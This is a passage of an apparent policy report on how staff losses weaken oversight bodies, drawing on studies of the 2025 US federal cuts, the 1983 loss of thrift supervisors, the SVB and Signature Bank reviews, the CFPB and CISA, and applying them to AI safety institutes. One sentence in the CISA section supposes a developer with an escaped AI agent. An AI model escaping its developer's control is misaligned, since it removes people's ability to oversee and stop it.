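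Across the federal government as a whole, capacity apparently did not fall faster than headcount after the 2025 reforms. In *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, Fenizia and Makridis (2026) compared federal employees with similar state and local employees before and after the reforms. The share of federal employees looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points in early 2025, but the increase disappeared later that year. Personnel records showed no meaningful change in the make-up of the workforce.

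This is evidence against a general flight of talent, but we can infer little from it about small expert teams, because the records cover only age, education, length of service and broad type of occupation. An institute could replace its only biosecurity tester with a policy analyst of the same age and education, and the figures would barely change. So selective departure remains a serious risk for AI teams, whose members have unusually good outside offers, but nobody has shown that it was a general effect of the 2025 cuts.

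### Handover, training and morale

Hiring a replacement can reduce capacity before restoring it. Suppose an office has ten investigators who each close one report a month. One leaves, so capacity falls to nine reports a month. The office then hires a replacement who closes nothing for the first three months and takes up half of a colleague's time. During those months, the office has ten employees again but can close only 8.5 reports a month, fewer than it could with nine. Software engineers call a similar effect Brooks's law: adding people to a late project makes it later. These figures are invented, and real training times depend on the specialism.

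A handover before the departure would shorten the training, but it takes time from both the person leaving and the person taking over. Whether a handover is possible depends on how people leave. Employees who accepted deferred resignation in 2025 could spend the months until the end of September on paid leave. They still counted as employees, so for several months the official headcount overstated how many people were working. GAO found that about 65% of the year's departures came in the second half, when many of these people left the payroll.

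Some agencies started hiring replacements before the employees who had accepted the offer had formally left. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, counted 8,642 people hired into those employees' units and occupations between February and August 2025. The Partnership thought many of the departing employees were probably already on leave. If so, the government was paying both them and their replacements, and the people best placed to train the new hires were not at work.

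People who stay may also work less well. Fenizia and Makridis found that federal employees' job satisfaction fell by about 0.40 standard deviations relative to that of state and local employees in the second quarter of 2025. A fall of that size would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. Engagement, measured with questions such as whether people know what is expected of them, fell by 0.17 standard deviations. Burnout rose by about 0.20 standard deviations at its peak, and more sharply among newer workers. These changes could plausibly reduce capacity, but the survey did not measure what the agencies produced.

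### What studies of turnover and downsizing have found

Some of the best causal evidence comes from Brazil, where a new mayor can replace many public employees. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party had barely lost an election with towns where it had barely won. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In towns with a new party, pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th.

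In a 2018 version of the study, Akhtari and colleagues found that a change of party raised the replacement rate within a year by 28 percentage points for headteachers and 11 for teachers. In schools outside the town's control, neither staff turnover nor test scores changed, which rules out a local recession or a rise in crime as the cause. Overall spending did not fall, and the share spent on education rose for a while. The new headteachers had less experience and the new teachers less education, but these differences explained only part of the drop in scores. Staff in the affected towns also reported less training and less collaboration, which suggests that the disruption itself did harm.

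The Brazilian schools lost quality while they were replacing people, not shrinking, which helps separate the effect of upheaval from the effect of cuts. But the effect of upheaval may not carry over to other countries. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian result but found no effect on test scores when he applied the same method to Chile. He concluded that the evidence from the two countries together points to a weakly negative effect.

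Brazilian health services offer a case closer to a staff cut. Toral found in *Turnover* that after a mayor lost a close election, the outgoing government dismissed temporary employees and hired more permanent civil servants, and healthcare delivery fell before the winner took office. The new mayor's policies therefore cannot explain the decline.

Studies of downsizing mostly report correlations. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance*, a meta-analysis of 300 correlations, found a correlation of −0.17 between reductions in force and an organisation's performance, compared with −0.15 for voluntary departures and −0.01 for other dismissals. A correlation of −0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in performance between organisations, and part of it may arise because organisations that are already doing badly are more likely to lay people off. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover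 as a Predictor of Firm Performance* found an overall correlation of only −0.03 between turnover and performance across 48 samples, though it varied considerably with the setting. *Collective turnover* also found a negative relationship, but not a linear one, so doubling the number of departures need not double the harm.

An average across many organisations is a weak guide to a team of a few dozen specialists. Much of this evidence also comes from companies, and Rubin warned in *Downsizing* against assuming that what is good for business is good for government.

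Researchers have studied missing leaders in US federal agencies more closely than missing staff. Piper and Lewis (2022) found that agencies whose top posts had lacked a confirmed leader for three or four years had performance ratings about one standard deviation lower than agencies with steady leadership. That gap would put an otherwise average agency in roughly the bottom sixth. They thought the most likely causes were leaders' short time horizons, low morale and less investment from the outside groups an agency relies on.

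In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2026) found a similar link using ratings by federal executives who work closely with the agencies they judge. Both results are correlations, which could arise because troubled agencies find it harder to attract leaders. CAISSI has also lacked a permanent director for months rather than years.

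### When a smaller body can do as well

Some cuts arguably do no harm. In the queue example, the office could keep the delay at half a month after a 20% cut by turning away two of its eight monthly reports, since 1 ÷ (8 − 6) = 0.5. If those two reports were trivial, or if another agency was already handling them, the public would lose nothing. AI incident response has room for such savings because a developer may have to report the same event to four government bodies. One shared desk could receive the report for all of them.

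The people who leave may also be the ones an organisation can best spare. In the early 1990s Illinois offered its experienced teachers money to retire early. *Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim, 2014) found that the programme did not lower test scores and probably raised them, most clearly in poorer schools. The median retiring teacher had 27 years of experience and the replacement had less than three, according to Education Next's *Early Teacher Retirement Program Does Not Adversely Affect Student Achievement*. As one explanation, Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim suggest that less effective teachers may have been more likely to accept the offer. The correlation of −0.01 for dismissals is consistent with this, since managers who can choose whom to dismiss seem able to do so with little harm to the organisation.

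Cuts also save money. The 22 agencies that GAO studied had nearly 256,000 fewer employees in January 2026 than in December 2024, a fall of over 11%. Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated the saving at about $41 billion a year, Columbia Gorge News reported. That is about $160,000 a year for each job lost. A government could put that money to good use elsewhere, so defenders of the old staffing level need to show what the extra people achieved.

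The argument is weaker for small AI bodies than for large departments. Illinois replaced its retiring teachers and could draw on many other people who knew how to teach, whereas few people can test an advanced AI model. Offices whose work arrives unpredictably also need spare time, which is easy to mistake for waste. The office in the queue example is idle a fifth of the time, and without that slack its reports would take months.

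### Telling useful trimming from lost capacity

Output alone is a poor test of whether a staff cut did harm. The number of closed reports can stay the same while delays quadruple, so steady output does not prove that a cut was harmless. Falling output is not proof of harm either. *How to Waste a Crisis*, which used data on US libraries, argued that ineffective departments can respond to a budget cut by producing less, so that they look like effective departments short of money. The less productive libraries did reduce their output by more than expected. Better measures would also cover speed, quality and skills.

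| What to measure | Sign of useful trimming | Sign of lost capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to completion and age of the oldest open case | Steady, with cases as difficult as before | Rising, or steady only because staff turn away hard cases |
| Errors that outsiders find when they repeat a sample of the work | As few as before | More missed flaws and more reopened cases |
| Work that the body has stopped | Nobody needs it, or another body does it | People still need it and nobody does it |
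| People able to perform each essential function | At least two | One or none |
| Empty posts | They stay empty without extra overtime or contractors | The body refills them or pays contractors for the same work |

By June 2026, the Partnership could match 20,557 people who had left under the deferred resignation offer with a new hire in the same unit and occupation. That is about one in six of everyone who took the offer, and their agencies evidently still needed someone to do those jobs. The lack of a match for the rest does not show that their jobs were unnecessary, because for much of the period agencies could hire only one person for every four who left.

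For a testing body, the quality of its work matters most and is the hardest thing to see from outside. One direct check would be to give the team a model with faults known only to the checkers and count how many it finds. The result means little without a score from before the cut. A comparison with a similar team that lost nobody would also help, because models and attacks change quickly and the score might have fallen even without the cut. The checks would have to continue for at least a year, since queues build slowly and people can cover for missing colleagues for a while. GAO's reports on the 2025 cuts count employees and do not measure how much capacity the agencies lost.

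## What happened when financial regulators lost staff?

The best evidence comes from 1983, when a US office that supervised savings and loan associations moved from Arkansas to Texas and most of its supervisory staff resigned. The lenders it oversaw took more risks over the next two years, and more of them probably failed as a result. Later cases are harder to interpret. Staff shortages weakened the supervision of two large banks that failed in 2023, but officials were also slow to act on problems their staff had already found. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, courts have blocked mass layoffs since 2025, yet the bureau has almost stopped bringing new public cases, apparently because its leaders chose to.

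### From Little Rock to Dallas

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The ninth district's bank, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, was based in Little Rock. Texans had campaigned since the 1950s to move it to Dallas. In 1983 the national board agreed, mainly because Dallas had better air connections, and the office moved only a few months later, in September.

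The bank offered its employees little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, including the chief. Most of the eleven who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles, and they split the territory along the Red River. According to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), the staff figures come from Washington Post articles. Nobody had planned this loss, but before the move the bank's president had warned the national board that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market".

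Two economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, later used the move to measure the effects of supervision. They published their study as *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021). The detailed figures come from their 2018 working paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, and may differ slightly from the published ones.

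Two kinds of official oversaw thrifts. Examiners worked for the national board and checked the books for rule violations, but they could not question the value of a loan. Supervisors worked for the regional bank and visited thrifts, judged the quality of loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to fix problems. The resignations removed the supervisors, and the move also disrupted the examiners' work. In the following year, examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the ninth district but held steady nationally.

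The loss was greater than that figure, because most of the remaining examinations were visits of less than a day, whereas examinations had normally lasted several days. The district's examiners were also less experienced. In fiscal 1984, 43% of them were trainees, about twice the national share. Recruitment was slow, partly because the White House budget office ordered staff reductions at the end of 1983 and the district needed an exemption to hire more examiners.

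### What the thrifts did

Kandrac and Schlusche measured the share of each thrift's assets in risky property investments, such as loans for offices and for building projects. They then compared changes in the ninth district with changes elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the ninth district) − (change in other districts)

The comparison included only federally chartered thrifts, which all followed the same national rules, so a difference in regulation cannot explain the result. The ninth district's thrifts already held more of these investments before the move, at 9.8% of assets compared with 7.3% elsewhere. The method allows for a constant gap like this one, but it assumes that holdings in the two groups would have changed in parallel if the supervisors had stayed, as they had in the year before.

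After the move, the risky share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere. Adjusting for the local economy and each thrift's finances lowers the estimate to about 3.3 points. Both figures are averages over the whole period, and the gap had grown to more than 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts had little money of their own to absorb losses, on average about 3.5% of assets by the mid-1980s, so even modest losses on the extra loans could have made many insolvent.

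The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported ratio of capital to assets rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, but much of that capital consisted of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, the ratio fell by about one percentage point. A regulator that relied on the reported figures would have thought the thrifts were getting safer.

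Kandrac and Schlusche tested several other explanations for the extra risk.

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the oil price affected lending | Compare Arkansas with Missouri, a similar state outside the district, since neither produced much oil | Arkansas thrifts added about 5 points more risky investment, after adjustments |
| The same | Compare the district with five other oil-producing states | An effect of similar size |
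| Reckless lenders in Texas caused the rise | Compare Texas with the rest of the district, then leave Texas out | No clear difference, and almost the same overall result |
| Thrifts close to failure were gambling | Compare thrifts with more and less capital | No clear difference |
| Something else in the region encouraged risky lending | Repeat the analysis on similar commercial banks, which had a different supervisor | No statistically significant effect |

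The comparison with commercial banks is the most persuasive of these, because those banks lent in the same local markets but had not lost their supervisors. In early 1986 the chairman of the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for an intensive six-week effort. For many thrifts, this was the first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The timing also supports the conclusion, because the gap in risk-taking between the ninth district and the others stopped growing once the borrowed staff arrived.

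The whole district lost its supervisors at once, so the paper effectively studies only one event. It treats counties as separate cases when calculating margins of error, which probably makes its estimates look more precise than they are. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had also just opened risky markets to thrifts, and supervisors may matter less when the businesses they oversee have fewer new ways to take risks.

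### How many thrifts failed because of it

The evidence on failures is less direct. Kandrac and Schlusche measured how strongly each kind of risk predicted failure among thrifts outside the district, then used that relationship to estimate the effect of the extra risk inside it. By this calculation, the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30%, which would take the probability from 26% to about 31%. They attributed roughly 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of about $5.4 billion to the government's deposit insurance fund.

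Kandrac and Schlusche called this calculation naive. To reach 24 failures, they appear to have applied their result to all of the nearly 500 thrifts in the district, including state-chartered ones that their main analysis left out. The district had about 170 federally chartered thrifts, and five percentage points of 170 is only eight or nine. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than the number of failures or the cost.

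Thrift failures also cost more in the ninth district than elsewhere. Before any adjustments, the cost relative to the thrift's assets was 48 percentage points higher, and a large gap remained after adjustments. One reason was delay, during which thrifts could keep making bad loans. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed. The cost of commercial bank failures was not clearly different in the district, so a weak regional economy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

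### Silicon Valley Bank

Most regulators lose capacity more slowly than the Little Rock office did. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed within two days of each other, and that April the agencies responsible for them published reviews of their own work. The reviews draw on internal records and interviews and have no comparison group, so the causes they list are plausible, but we can't tell from them how much each one mattered.

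The Federal Reserve (2023) attributed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank first to the bank's managers, who did not control basic risks, and then to the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who did not act forcefully enough. Staffing was a smaller part of the explanation. From 2016 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37% before inflation, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41%.

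Supervisors spent fewer hours on SVB each year from 2017 to 2019, while the bank was growing quickly. The pandemic then led to cancelled examinations. Many of the examiners came from a pool that usually dealt with smaller banks, and the Federal Reserve thought they may have lacked experience with one so large and complex. When SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, it moved to a more intensive supervision programme. The San Francisco office received approval for a team of 20 in June 2021, but had only 15 people in place by December 2022.

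However, even with the staff they had, the supervisors found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank ended 2022 with 31 unresolved supervisory findings. That December, the team warned senior officials in a memo that the bank's greatest weakness in a recession would be its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back. Clients had already withdrawn $49 billion that year.

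Supervisors had also considered lowering SVB's governance rating in late 2021. They decided with senior staff that they needed more evidence, because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months before. They lowered the rating in August 2022, but an agreement to commit the bank to fixing its weaknesses was still a draft when SVB failed almost seven months later.

Policy had made this sort of caution more likely. In 2018 the Federal Reserve's board raised the size threshold for the intensive programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which kept SVB out of it for at least three more years. Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one. No written order required this, and the reviewers found it hard to judge how much the pressure had affected SVB. Five more people might have shortened some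 of the delays, but they would have faced the same pressure to gather more proof.

The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also treated judgement as part of the problem. It recommended guidance for supervisors on weighing future risks alongside a bank's current financial results.

### Signature Bank

Missing staff mattered more at Signature Bank in New York. Its main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. In a review of its own supervision, the FDIC (2023) reported that an average of 40% of the examiner posts for large banks in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020. The region had 61 such posts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FDIC Says Signature Oversight Hampered by Lack of New York Staff*, so on average about 24 had no permanent examiner.

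The FDIC could not adequately staff its Signature Bank team at any point from 2017 to 2023, and it completed some planned reviews late or not at all. Examiners were generally supposed to send the bank a formal letter within 50 to 60 days of discussing a review with it. In 24 of 36 cases, the letter took at least 100 days, according to a House Financial Services Committee summary (2023). The FDIC concluded that vacancies and skill gaps on the team had delayed its discovery of the bank's weaknesses.

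The FDIC had approval to fill these posts but could not find the people. It advertised for a lead examiner for the bank twice in late 2021 and early 2022 and found no qualified applicants, according to passages of the review quoted in bankregblog's *SBNY's Data Issues*. Private companies and other regulators paid more, and New York was expensive. The FDIC reached a new pay agreement in 2022, but its inspector general also recommended that it rethink how it attracts and keeps staff. The online entry for FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* lists that recommendation as open.

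Despite the shortage, the FDIC's reviewers held its New York managers responsible for deciding how to use scarce staff and for acting when Signature Bank ignored advice. Examiners had repeatedly found weaknesses in how Signature managed its liquidity, yet the office rated the bank's management satisfactory until the day before the bank failed. The reviewers thought a downgrade would have been prudent as early as the second half of 2021. In at least one case, managers also held back a current review until the previous year's annual report had gone out, a delay that more examiners would not have prevented.

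A fully staffed team would probably have found problems sooner and communicated them faster, but it is much less clear whether it would have saved Signature. The FDIC blamed the failure mainly on the bank's poor management, and the immediate cause was a rush of withdrawals after SVB collapsed.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to police products such as mortgages and credit cards. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, announced plans to cut its headcount by 90%. The employees' union sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the layoffs while the case continued.

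A year later the administration proposed a smaller cut to the CFPB, from 1,174 employees to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). That is a 53% reduction, but Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, described it as about two-thirds. Both can be right if Cai's figure starts from an earlier headcount of nearly 1,700, in which case the bureau had already lost about 500 people without a mass layoff.

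In June 2026 an appeals court sent the case back to Jackson and refused to let the layoffs go ahead in the meantime. On 10 July Jackson paused the dispute at both sides' request so that a new director could decide what to do with the plan, but the injunction remains in force. According to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026), the bureau's chief financial officer told the court that the bureau could afford its current staff indefinitely if spending grew no faster than an official index of labour costs. Lack of money therefore does not explain the plan to halve the staff.

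The injunction has kept many staff in their jobs, but their work has changed. In the year to June 2026, the bureau began one new public enforcement action. It closed about 40% of its pending investigations, ended 16 existing orders against companies early and narrowed its examinations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau’s Regulatory* (2026).

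These changes look more like policy choices than effects of a staff shortage. An understaffed office usually builds up a backlog, but the bureau closed cases and gave reasons. It told Congress that it was dropping investigations in markets it no longer considered a priority, such as student lending, and concentrating on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. It also defended ending the old orders by saying that most of the companies had already paid what they owed. Staff losses may have reduced what the bureau could do, but with more than 1,100 employees it could surely have brought more than one new case in a year if its leaders had wanted to.

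The bureau could still lose many of its people without a layoff. In May 2026 it said it would reassign all staff to its Washington headquarters, which Cai thought would probably lead people to resign. July's pause covers only the layoff plan, so it does not stop the bureau from ordering people back to the office. The Little Rock office lost 77% of its supervision division through a relocation, without dismissing anyone.

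The dispute remained unresolved in the autumn of 2026. Vought's term as acting director ended on 1 August, and Mark Paoletta replaced him. The Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 on 17 September to approve Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director, but the full Senate had not yet scheduled a vote, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026). If no director is in place by 3 January 2027, the two sides must tell the court the next day whether the pause should continue.

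The law firm Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (10 November 2026) described the bureau's enforcement as still reduced and suggested that the bureau might regain its former standing only after the next president takes office in January 2029.

### What carries over to AI bodies

The Little Rock study suggests that when overseers leave, the main harm can come from how companies behave without supervision. How far this applies to AI depends on an overseer's powers. Thrifts had to show supervisors their financial records, and supervisors could press them to change their practices. The US institute tests models only with a developer's agreement and cannot fine anyone, so a developer would gain less freedom if the institute lost its testers. The EU AI Office is a closer match, because it can demand documents and the Commission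 can impose fines. A developer that expected nobody there to read its documents would be similarly tempted to cut corners, though nobody has measured this.

Bank regulators also have far more data. Kandrac and Schlusche could reconstruct events decades later because hundreds of thrifts had filed the same financial reports at regular intervals, and enough had collapsed that researchers could tell which risks mattered. Only a few developers build the most advanced AI models. They have no standard reports on a model's dangers, and there have been few serious failures to learn from. A similar study would be almost impossible if an AI institute lost most of its staff, so a lack of measured harm would be weak evidence that the cuts were safe.

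The thrifts' improving capital ratios show the risk of relying on companies' own reports. If California's emergency office lost the staff who can notice what an incident report leaves out, it might have only the developer's account, and the number and tone of the reports might not reveal a problem.

The 1986 rescue would also be harder to repeat in AI testing. The borrowed supervisors did not know the ninth district's thrifts, but they had a legal right to see the books and knew how to read them. Borrowed AI testers would often need the developer's permission, and they would need suitable computing power and time to learn how the model behaves.

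The SVB case more closely resembles the events of June 2026, when CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but had little influence on what the government did about them. Like SVB's supervisors, CAISI had trouble getting others to act on what it knew. Hiring more testers would help much less when officials ignore an institute's findings than when the institute misses dangers or finds them too late. The CFPB case also shows that even a court order protecting jobs cannot make leaders use their staff.

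Delay may do more harm in AI. The ninth district went about two years without normal supervision, but the bad loans were still on the thrifts' books when outside examiners arrived, and the examiners could act on what they found. Developers can release several generations of models in two years. If a developer publishes a model's weights before anyone has tested the model properly, testers can later warn people about the danger, but nobody can recall the copies.

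## What happened when the US cyber agency lost a third of its staff?

CISA, the main US civilian cyber agency, lost about a third of its employees between January 2025 and August 2026. Its round-the-clock operations centre stayed open, and it kept publishing warnings about software flaws that attackers were using. But it had fewer threat hunters and regional advisers, and it gave the states less help. In early 2026, a 76-day funding lapse sent most of its remaining staff home. By March 2026 the administration was trying to hire again. Nobody has published a measurement of how much slower or worse the agency's work became. The evidence is mostly staff numbers, a few counts of output and accounts from people inside and outside the agency.

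### The closest comparison for AI incident response

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps companies and local governments protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. No other US body comes closer to doing AI incident response, because CISA's staff already do every part of that job for ordinary cyber breaches, at any hour. Its red teams simulate attacks to find an organisation's weaknesses, much as testers at an AI safety institute look for weaknesses in a model.

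The agency's AI duties are growing too. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the agency was helping to set up the classified model tests that Trump ordered in June.

CISA is much larger than any AI safety institute, so it can move people between teams after a cut. An institute with a few dozen testers has far less room to do that. CISA can order federal agencies to fix a flaw, but like an AI safety institute, it mostly relies on private companies choosing to work with it. Companies are less likely to do so if they no longer know anyone at the agency.

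### From 3,300 employees to 2,200

| Date | Employees | Fall since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 3,300 | |
| May 2025 | 2,540 | 23% |
| December 2025 | 2,389 | 28% |
| February 2026 | 2,341 | 29% |
| August 2026 | About 2,200 | 33% |

MeriTalk reported the 2025 figures, and CISA's acting director gave Congress the February 2026 figure. The August figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts*.

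Most of the people who left in the first five months took a buyout. According to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office*, about 174 had accepted the first deferred resignation offer by late March 2025, and about 600 took a second offer that ended their employment in late May. Together that is about 774 people, close to the 760 drop in headcount. Axios put total departures at roughly 1,000, but that figure probably included contractors and may have included people on administrative leave, who would still have counted as employees.

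Managers had little control over who left. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* reports that employees had to accept or refuse the second offer before DHS published its plans for the agency. At staff meetings, CISA's leaders said they did not know the plans or declined to answer. Fourteen senior leaders resigned, including the heads of several operational and regional divisions. Mark Montgomery, who directs a cyber policy commission, told Federal News Network that people had left "randomly from different jobs".

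Smaller losses followed. DHS announced layoffs during the October 2025 funding lapse that would have cut CISA's staff by 7% if all of them had fallen on the agency, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). DHS also reassigned about 70 CISA employees to its other offices, including immigration agencies, and moved just over 30 people into CISA, Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* reported.

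The losses also affected the agency's most important work. On 5 November 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, told staff in a memo that CISA had a vacancy rate of about 40% "across key mission areas", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The rate for the whole agency was probably lower. Nick Andersen, who replaced Gottumukkala in February 2026, counted 1,000 vacancies that March, which implies a rate of about 30%. Another estimate, based on the 3,732 posts in the White House's 2025 budget documents, is about 36%. If managers had been able to protect the key areas, the vacancy rate there should have been well below the agency's average.

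### What continued, shrank and stopped

The agency continued to respond to incidents. Gottumukkala told Congress in January 2026 that its operations centre had sorted more than 30,000 incidents by urgency in the previous year, and that the agency had supported more than 4,000 victims. He gave no earlier figures and did not say how long victims waited. A former senior official told Axios that "with hundreds of less people, we are undoubtedly doing less". Both statements can be true, since the agency could handle as many incidents as before but help victims more slowly or less thoroughly.

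Threat hunters search networks for intruders nobody has noticed yet. Axios listed reduced threat-hunting capacity among the main changes of 2025, but there is no public count of hunts before and after the cuts. In early 2026, six members of a highly technical threat-hunting and incident-response team resigned on one day, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*. The size of the team is not public. Software may have made up for some of the loss, since in 2025 CISA expanded a system that gives analysts a near-live view of attacks on federal computers. But the system covers only the networks where CISA has installed it, and someone still has to act on what it detects.

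Red-team testing also shrank, though nobody has said by how much. Bhakta reported that the probationary employees CISA dismissed included red-team members. The agency still offered security assessments to state and local governments in January 2026, so this kind of work probably did not stop. It also ran 149 cyber and physical security exercises between the start of 2025 and March 2026, but exercises mainly test whether people know what to do, while red teams try to break into their systems.

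The effect of the cuts is least clear for early warnings about ransomware. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, often after hours or days inside its network. CISA ran a programme to alert victims before their files were locked. David Stern, the driving force behind it, has left, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape amid Trump cuts*, a summary of reporting by CyberScoop, listed the agency's counter-ransomware initiative among its losses. There seem to be no published counts of warnings since the cuts, so it is impossible to tell whether they stopped or only became rarer.

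Warnings about software flaws held up much better. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using, so that organisations can fix those first. On 11 February 2026 Gottumukkala said CISA had added 257 entries under the Trump administration, and six weeks later Andersen put the total at 292. The funding lapse covered almost all of those six weeks, yet CISA added about six entries a week, compared with four or five a week before. The number of entries depends on what attackers do as well as on staffing. The work has a clear procedure and a small team can probably do it, which may be why it continued through both the staff cuts and the lapse.

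Regional staff were among the hardest hit. In CISA's ten regions, cybersecurity advisers and state coordinators work directly with utilities, companies and local officials. Gottumukkala's memo described "persistent vacancies" in some regions and ranked these jobs among the top hiring priorities. The Record reported that state, local and industry officials told a senator they had experienced "reduced responsiveness and support".

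The regional network still functioned to some extent. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at a hearing in November that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July 2026 and briefed officials in Michigan and elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. She was arguing against cuts to the programme that delivered the briefings, so she had reason to stress its value, but her example shows that CISA could still get an urgent warning to the people who needed it.

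Election security is the clearest case of work that largely stopped. CISA ended its funding for outside election security programmes and halted much of its own support for state and local election officials. This was a deliberate choice, as Trump and other Republicans had long objected to that work. It is therefore weak evidence of what the agency could have done with its remaining staff.

CISA also lost its main contact for AI. Lisa Einstein, its chief AI officer, resigned in February 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA did not receive early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, although other agencies did. Axios did not establish that the vacancy was the reason. An industry source told Axios that many of the remaining employees were experienced, but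 the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. A developer with an escaped agent would have the same difficulty and less time to find the right person.

### Partners, contracts and reviews

Some of CISA's capacity lay outside its own staff. Until the beginning of October 2025, it helped fund the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares cyber warnings and services among state and local governments. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre's operator then began charging fees, which forced many governments to cancel their memberships. DHS offered states and territories $91.7 million in cybersecurity grants in 2025, plus $12.1 million for tribal governments. But a town that uses a grant to buy better software may still not be warned when a neighbouring town is attacked.

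In March 2025 DHS had also abolished the council under which companies and officials could discuss infrastructure threats and make recommendations together. Several joint working groups had to suspend their work. Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, said she planned to revive the council in a more active form, but by June industry officials had not seen a plan.

In April 2025, CISA narrowly avoided letting its contract for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue expire, as Federal News Network noted. The catalogue, which a nonprofit called MITRE runs with CISA's money, gives each publicly known software flaw its own number so that companies, researchers and governments can be sure they are talking about the same one. If the contract had expired, the catalogue would have stopped adding flaws even if no CISA employee had left, and this would have affected security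 teams around the world.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major breaches and published what had gone wrong. DHS dismissed its members in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees. They were investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state that had broken into American telecommunications networks, and the inquiry ended without a report. In August 2025 CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about the same hackers. Network operators can use an advisory to look for intruders, but it does not replace an independent account of whose mistakes let them in. Losing a review board makes it more likely that the same mistakes will cause another incident, even though it does not slow the response to current ones.

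### The 2026 funding lapse

DHS had no approved funding from 14 February until 30 April 2026, according to MEAWW's *1,100 cyber guards gone as Mullin defends 'greatest mission'*. Three days before the lapse began, Gottumukkala (2026) told Congress in *Oversight Hearing* that CISA planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees (38%) at work, unpaid until funding returned.

CISA had kept almost the same number at work in the previous autumn's lapse, when the department's plan listed 889 of 2,540 employees, or 35%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. (Axios mistakenly reported this as the share sent home.) The plan for a possible lapse in 2023 would have kept 571 of 3,117, or 18%, Federal News Network reported. So the agency entered the 2026 lapse with more people at work than it had planned for in 2023, despite having almost 800 fewer employees.

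*Funding Lapse and Security Gaps* (2026), a set of statements to the House Homeland Security Committee, includes Andersen's account of the first five weeks. That account and Gottumukkala's testimony show how the lapse affected different kinds of work.

| Effect of the lapse | Work |
|---|---|
| Continued | The 24-hour operations centre, responses to imminent threats, urgent warnings about flaws and incidents, and shared security services for federal agencies |
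| Delayed | Some incident response, security assessments, training and exercises |
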